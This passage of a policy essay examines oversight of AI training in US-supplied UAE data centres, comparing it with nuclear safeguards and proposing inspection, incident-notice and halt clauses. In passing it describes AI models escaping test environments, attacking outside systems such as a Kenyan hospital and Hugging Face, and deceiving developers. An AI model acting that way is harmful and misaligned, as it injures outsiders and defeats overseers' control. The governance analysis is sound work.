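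Other details come from press reports. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the two governments had a preliminary understanding to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Neither government has published such a figure, and the approvals announced since then cover far fewer chips.

The motives are also in dispute. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee alleges that officials and companies linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the 2025 inauguration. It lists at least ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including access to chips. The sequence does not prove that the investment led to the decisions. But because the administration can grant access without publishing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for as much as it could have.

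### Nothing on safety during training

The published US-UAE documents contain no provisions for inspecting or evaluating AI models, no duty to report incidents involving them, and no right to halt a training run. An agreement with a host state meant to address risks before a model's release might include such terms.

The agreements provide for inspection of chips. When critics warned that the chips might end up in China, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that an inspector could visit a data centre and "count the racks", according to The National (2025). He had earlier said that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". This is a fair answer about smuggling, since a full rack of GB300s weighs more than a tonne, but an inspector would learn nothing about the models running on the racks by counting them.

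The licences of November 2025 include reporting requirements, but their text is unpublished, so it is hard to judge which incidents must be reported. The requirements might cover a break-in or the theft of model weights. They probably do not cover a model that escapes its test environment, because American officials have described them only in terms of security and diversion.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 covers "responsible AI", which is the closest of its subjects to model evaluation, but Microsoft does not explain what the agreement requires on it. Both companies also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, where appropriate "before and during training", and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set. G42 has therefore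 publicly promised much of what a safety clause would require, but neither government can enforce that promise.

The most useful feature for this purpose is G42's tracking system, which the company announced in February 2026. G42 says the system verifies the location of its chips and provides "continuous transparency" about who uses them. The embassy says it also tracks every workload with cryptography. Such a system could presumably also measure how much computing power each customer uses for training, which would reveal a large run before it ended. But it is meant to detect customers who should not have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the scheme is a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

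### Who has legal power on the campus

Suppose OpenAI tests an unreleased model in Abu Dhabi and the model breaks into a hospital's servers in Kenya.

As the host state, the UAE could search the site and shut down the machines if its own law allowed. It could also pass a law, without asking the US government, that requires every developer on the campus to test its models and report escapes. But it has less incentive to do so, because strict rules might drive away the American companies it has spent years attracting.

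The United States, as OpenAI's home country, could act through the company's managers in San Francisco. It could also use export law to investigate how the company used the chips or to refuse it more chips. California's SB 53 would still apply to OpenAI.

Local subsidiaries complicate this, because American companies usually operate abroad through companies formed under local law, and the UAE could forbid an Emirati subsidiary from obeying an American order. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, a Dutch court told an American company's subsidiary to ignore such an order. The US government would still have power over the parent company.

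If G42 ran the test on its own chips, the United States could rely only on export law. The phrase "become U.S. companies" may therefore matter more than its drafters intended. International law normally treats a company as a national of the state under whose law it was formed, so the United States would gain new authority over G42 if the parent company reincorporated in Delaware, but not if G42 only sold shares to Americans.

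Kenya would have to ask the UAE or the United States for help, and none of the published arrangements obliges either country to tell Kenya that the attack took place.

The UAE has consented to American inspections before. The embassy notes that US customs officers at Abu Dhabi's airport check travellers bound for the United States and enforce American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security also stations an export control officer in the country. None of these officials examines AI models, but their presence shows that the Emirati government does not object in principle to American inspectors on its soil.

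### What nuclear agreements do

Nuclear trade offers a more developed model. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the United States may export reactors and their fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with it. The UAE's agreement came into force in December 2009. A South Korean consortium built the four reactors at Barakah, the country's first nuclear plant, but they contain American technology, so the American conditions matter there too.

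These conditions still apply to nuclear material after it is exported. The UAE may not pass it to another country without American consent, and must protect it against theft. The conditions also cover material that a reactor produces from American fuel, and they continue even if the agreement ends. If the UAE exploded a nuclear device or abandoned international inspection, the United States could demand the material and equipment back. The UAE also agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two activities that can produce the explosive material for a bomb.

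The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, carries out the inspections. It has no power of its own to enter a country, so it relies on agreements in which each state promises to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. Under an additional protocol, which the UAE has accepted, inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. A state can break its promise, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors in 2002, but expelling inspectors clearly warns other states.

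These inspections check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Reactor safety is left to each country's own regulator. The UAE set up its regulator in 2009, and it can order a reactor to shut down. A separate convention, adopted a few months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, requires states to notify others of an accident that could affect them across a border. The American chip arrangements with the UAE copy the nuclear rules on diversion. A model that attacks outsiders during a test is closer to a reactor accident, so an agreement on AI would need to draw on the rules for accidents as well as those for diversion.

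### An agreement for hazards before release

| Clause | Nuclear practice | Equivalent for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Conditions apply to exported material and to what a reactor makes from it | Duties apply to training, testing and internal use on exported chips, whether or not the developer plans a release |
| Declaration | The state declares its sites and material | The developer gives notice of large training runs and of tests with reduced safeguards |
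| Evaluation | The national regulator reviews a reactor's safety before it starts | Approved testers examine the model during training and before wide internal use |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit by agreement, sometimes at short notice | Inspectors see usage logs and monitoring records, and can question staff |
| Incident notice | States notify neighbours of accidents that could reach them | The developer reports escapes and thefts to the host and supplier, and they notify any state with a victim |
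| Halt | The national regulator can shut a reactor down | A named host official can suspend a run within hours, on request from the supplier or on their own initiative |
| Transfer | The supplier must consent before material moves on | Both states must consent before model weights leave the site |
| Duration | Conditions outlast the agreement | Duties last as long as the chips or weights remain |

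The legal trigger would need the most careful drafting. A clause limited to training runs above 10^26 operations would miss some frontier models, as well as tests like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. A safer clause would cover any developer that rents more than a certain number of chips, and require notice of particular activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability without its usual safeguards.

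A right to halt a run is only useful if an official can exercise it quickly. An attack like the one on Hugging Face can unfold in hours, so a process that began with a diplomatic note would be too slow. The host country's regulator is the natural choice because it already has authority over the building. It would need technical staff who could tell a real emergency from a false alarm, since stopping a large training run is expensive. To protect developers, the agreement could limit the first order to a few days and require a quick review.

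A duty to notify victims' states would be new in this field. It would have given Australia a right to hear about the Medicare breach from the United States instead of through an inbox for security tips. Two governments can promise to warn Kenya even though an agreement between them cannot give it a vote.

### Chips in return for inspection

Several researchers have proposed making access to chips the reward for accepting such rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the idea in the most detail. Each state would first regulate its own developers, requiring advance notice of large training runs and later risk assessments, stricter security and audits of data centres. Developers might eventually need a regulator's approval before starting a run.

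An International AI Agency would then check whether each state's rules met a common standard. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would rely on a register of individual chips and random audits of their locations. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help members benefit from the technology, giving them a reason to join beyond permission to buy chips.

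Belfield argues that chips suit this approach better than nuclear goods because few companies can make them. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A small group of supplier states could therefore enforce the bargain if they agreed among themselves.

Robert Trager and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023. An international body would certify states, and members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states and could also refuse to export chips to them. Both schemes certify states, which suits the period before release because a state has power over a data centre whether or not a model ever leaves it.

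Belfield assumes that developers will keep needing more computing power to build more capable models, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across many sites changed that. By December 2026, Kaplan's figures on Anthropic's training had made better algorithms a serious concern. Control over chips still limits how many copies of a model and how many experiments a developer can run, but it can no longer be relied on to stop a state without the newest chips from training a dangerous model.

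### Copying a model and stealing uranium

Nuclear inspection depends on material not multiplying, so if an inspector weighs the material and some is missing, something is wrong. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect a loss of weapons-ready material within about a month.

An agreement cannot safeguard model weights the way the IAEA safeguards uranium, because stealing a copy leaves nothing missing. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and inspectors visiting monthly would find the original still in place. The agreement therefore has to prevent theft through security at the site, including limits on how fast data can leave.

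The objection is weaker against the other clauses. A training run or test in progress is tied to particular machines, so an inspector can find it there and an official can stop it by cutting the power. Inspectors can also count chips, much as they can count uranium.

### Leverage after the chips arrive

The National (2025) quotes critics of the Emirati deal who warned that putting so many chips in the region would "prove difficult to reverse". A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, which a foreign supplier could withhold, but installed chips need electricity, which the host controls.

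Even dependence on imported fuel does not always give the supplier leverage. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress restricted exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur. India still refused full inspections, and France took over the supply in the 1980s.

The United States has a strong position in Abu Dhabi for now, because most of the planned campus has not been built and today's chips will be far behind the best within a few years. Washington could make each new stage of the campus depend on the results of inspections at the previous one. The July rule instead lets the eight American companies and the Emirati government fill their sites without seeking further approval. The April 2027 deadline gives the Commerce Department an obvious chance to add safety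 conditions, at least for G42.

Engineers have proposed chips that slow down unless the supplier renews a digital permit. Such chips would preserve leverage after delivery, but few governments would run hospital and ministry services on machines that a foreign power could switch off. Nvidia opposes such "kill switches", arguing that attackers could find and use them.

The UAE also has leverage over the United States. It has promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, and an administration that wants the money may not press the UAE hard over an incident report.

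### Inspecting a secret

Developers keep their training methods secret from competitors, and governments don't want rivals to know what models can do. OpenAI would not want Emirati officials to read its research records, and the US government would probably forbid it. If the UAE cannot see what happens inside the data centres and US inspectors need its permission to enter, the agreement could protect the developer from oversight by both governments.

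Nuclear and chemical inspectors face similar problems. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, a state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check. For AI, Belfield describes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The test doesn't show the auditor what the chip is calculating. Yonadav Shavit has proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's account of its training.

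Such methods can show that a run took place and how large it was, but not whether a model is deceiving its developer or whether staff ignored a warning. To find that out, someone has to test the model and read the internal messages. The most workable arrangement is probably a small team that both governments approve, with American members handling the most sensitive material. The team would have to tell the host government whether there is a danger, without saying how the model works.

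Secrecy about the agreement itself is much harder to justify. The president had to send the UAE's nuclear agreement to Congress before it could take effect, and anyone can read it. Its conditions include a ban on enrichment, which the public can check against inspectors' reports. On the chip arrangements, the public can read only four paragraphs, some press releases and a rule about who needs a licence.

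### The supplier that nobody inspects

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. Other members have complained about this for decades. The United States responded with a voluntary agreement, in force since 1980. It offers the IAEA a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to visit. The agreement excludes anything connected with national security.

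An agreement on AI would start with a similar imbalance, since federal law does not require OpenAI to admit inspectors in the United States. This imbalance would defeat the agreement's purpose, because a company that found the Emirati rules burdensome could run its riskiest tests in Texas. Both breaches of summer 2026 came from an American developer, and nothing suggests that stricter rules in the Gulf would have prevented them.

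Belfield's scheme would resolve this in principle, since the agency would certify every member's rules, including the supplier's. But the United States seems very unlikely to let an international body judge whether American companies may buy American chips. If Congress regulated American developers first, the US government could make the more modest request that the UAE apply the same rules to everyone else on the campus. In exchange, it could offer Emirati officials the reports on American companies' work there.
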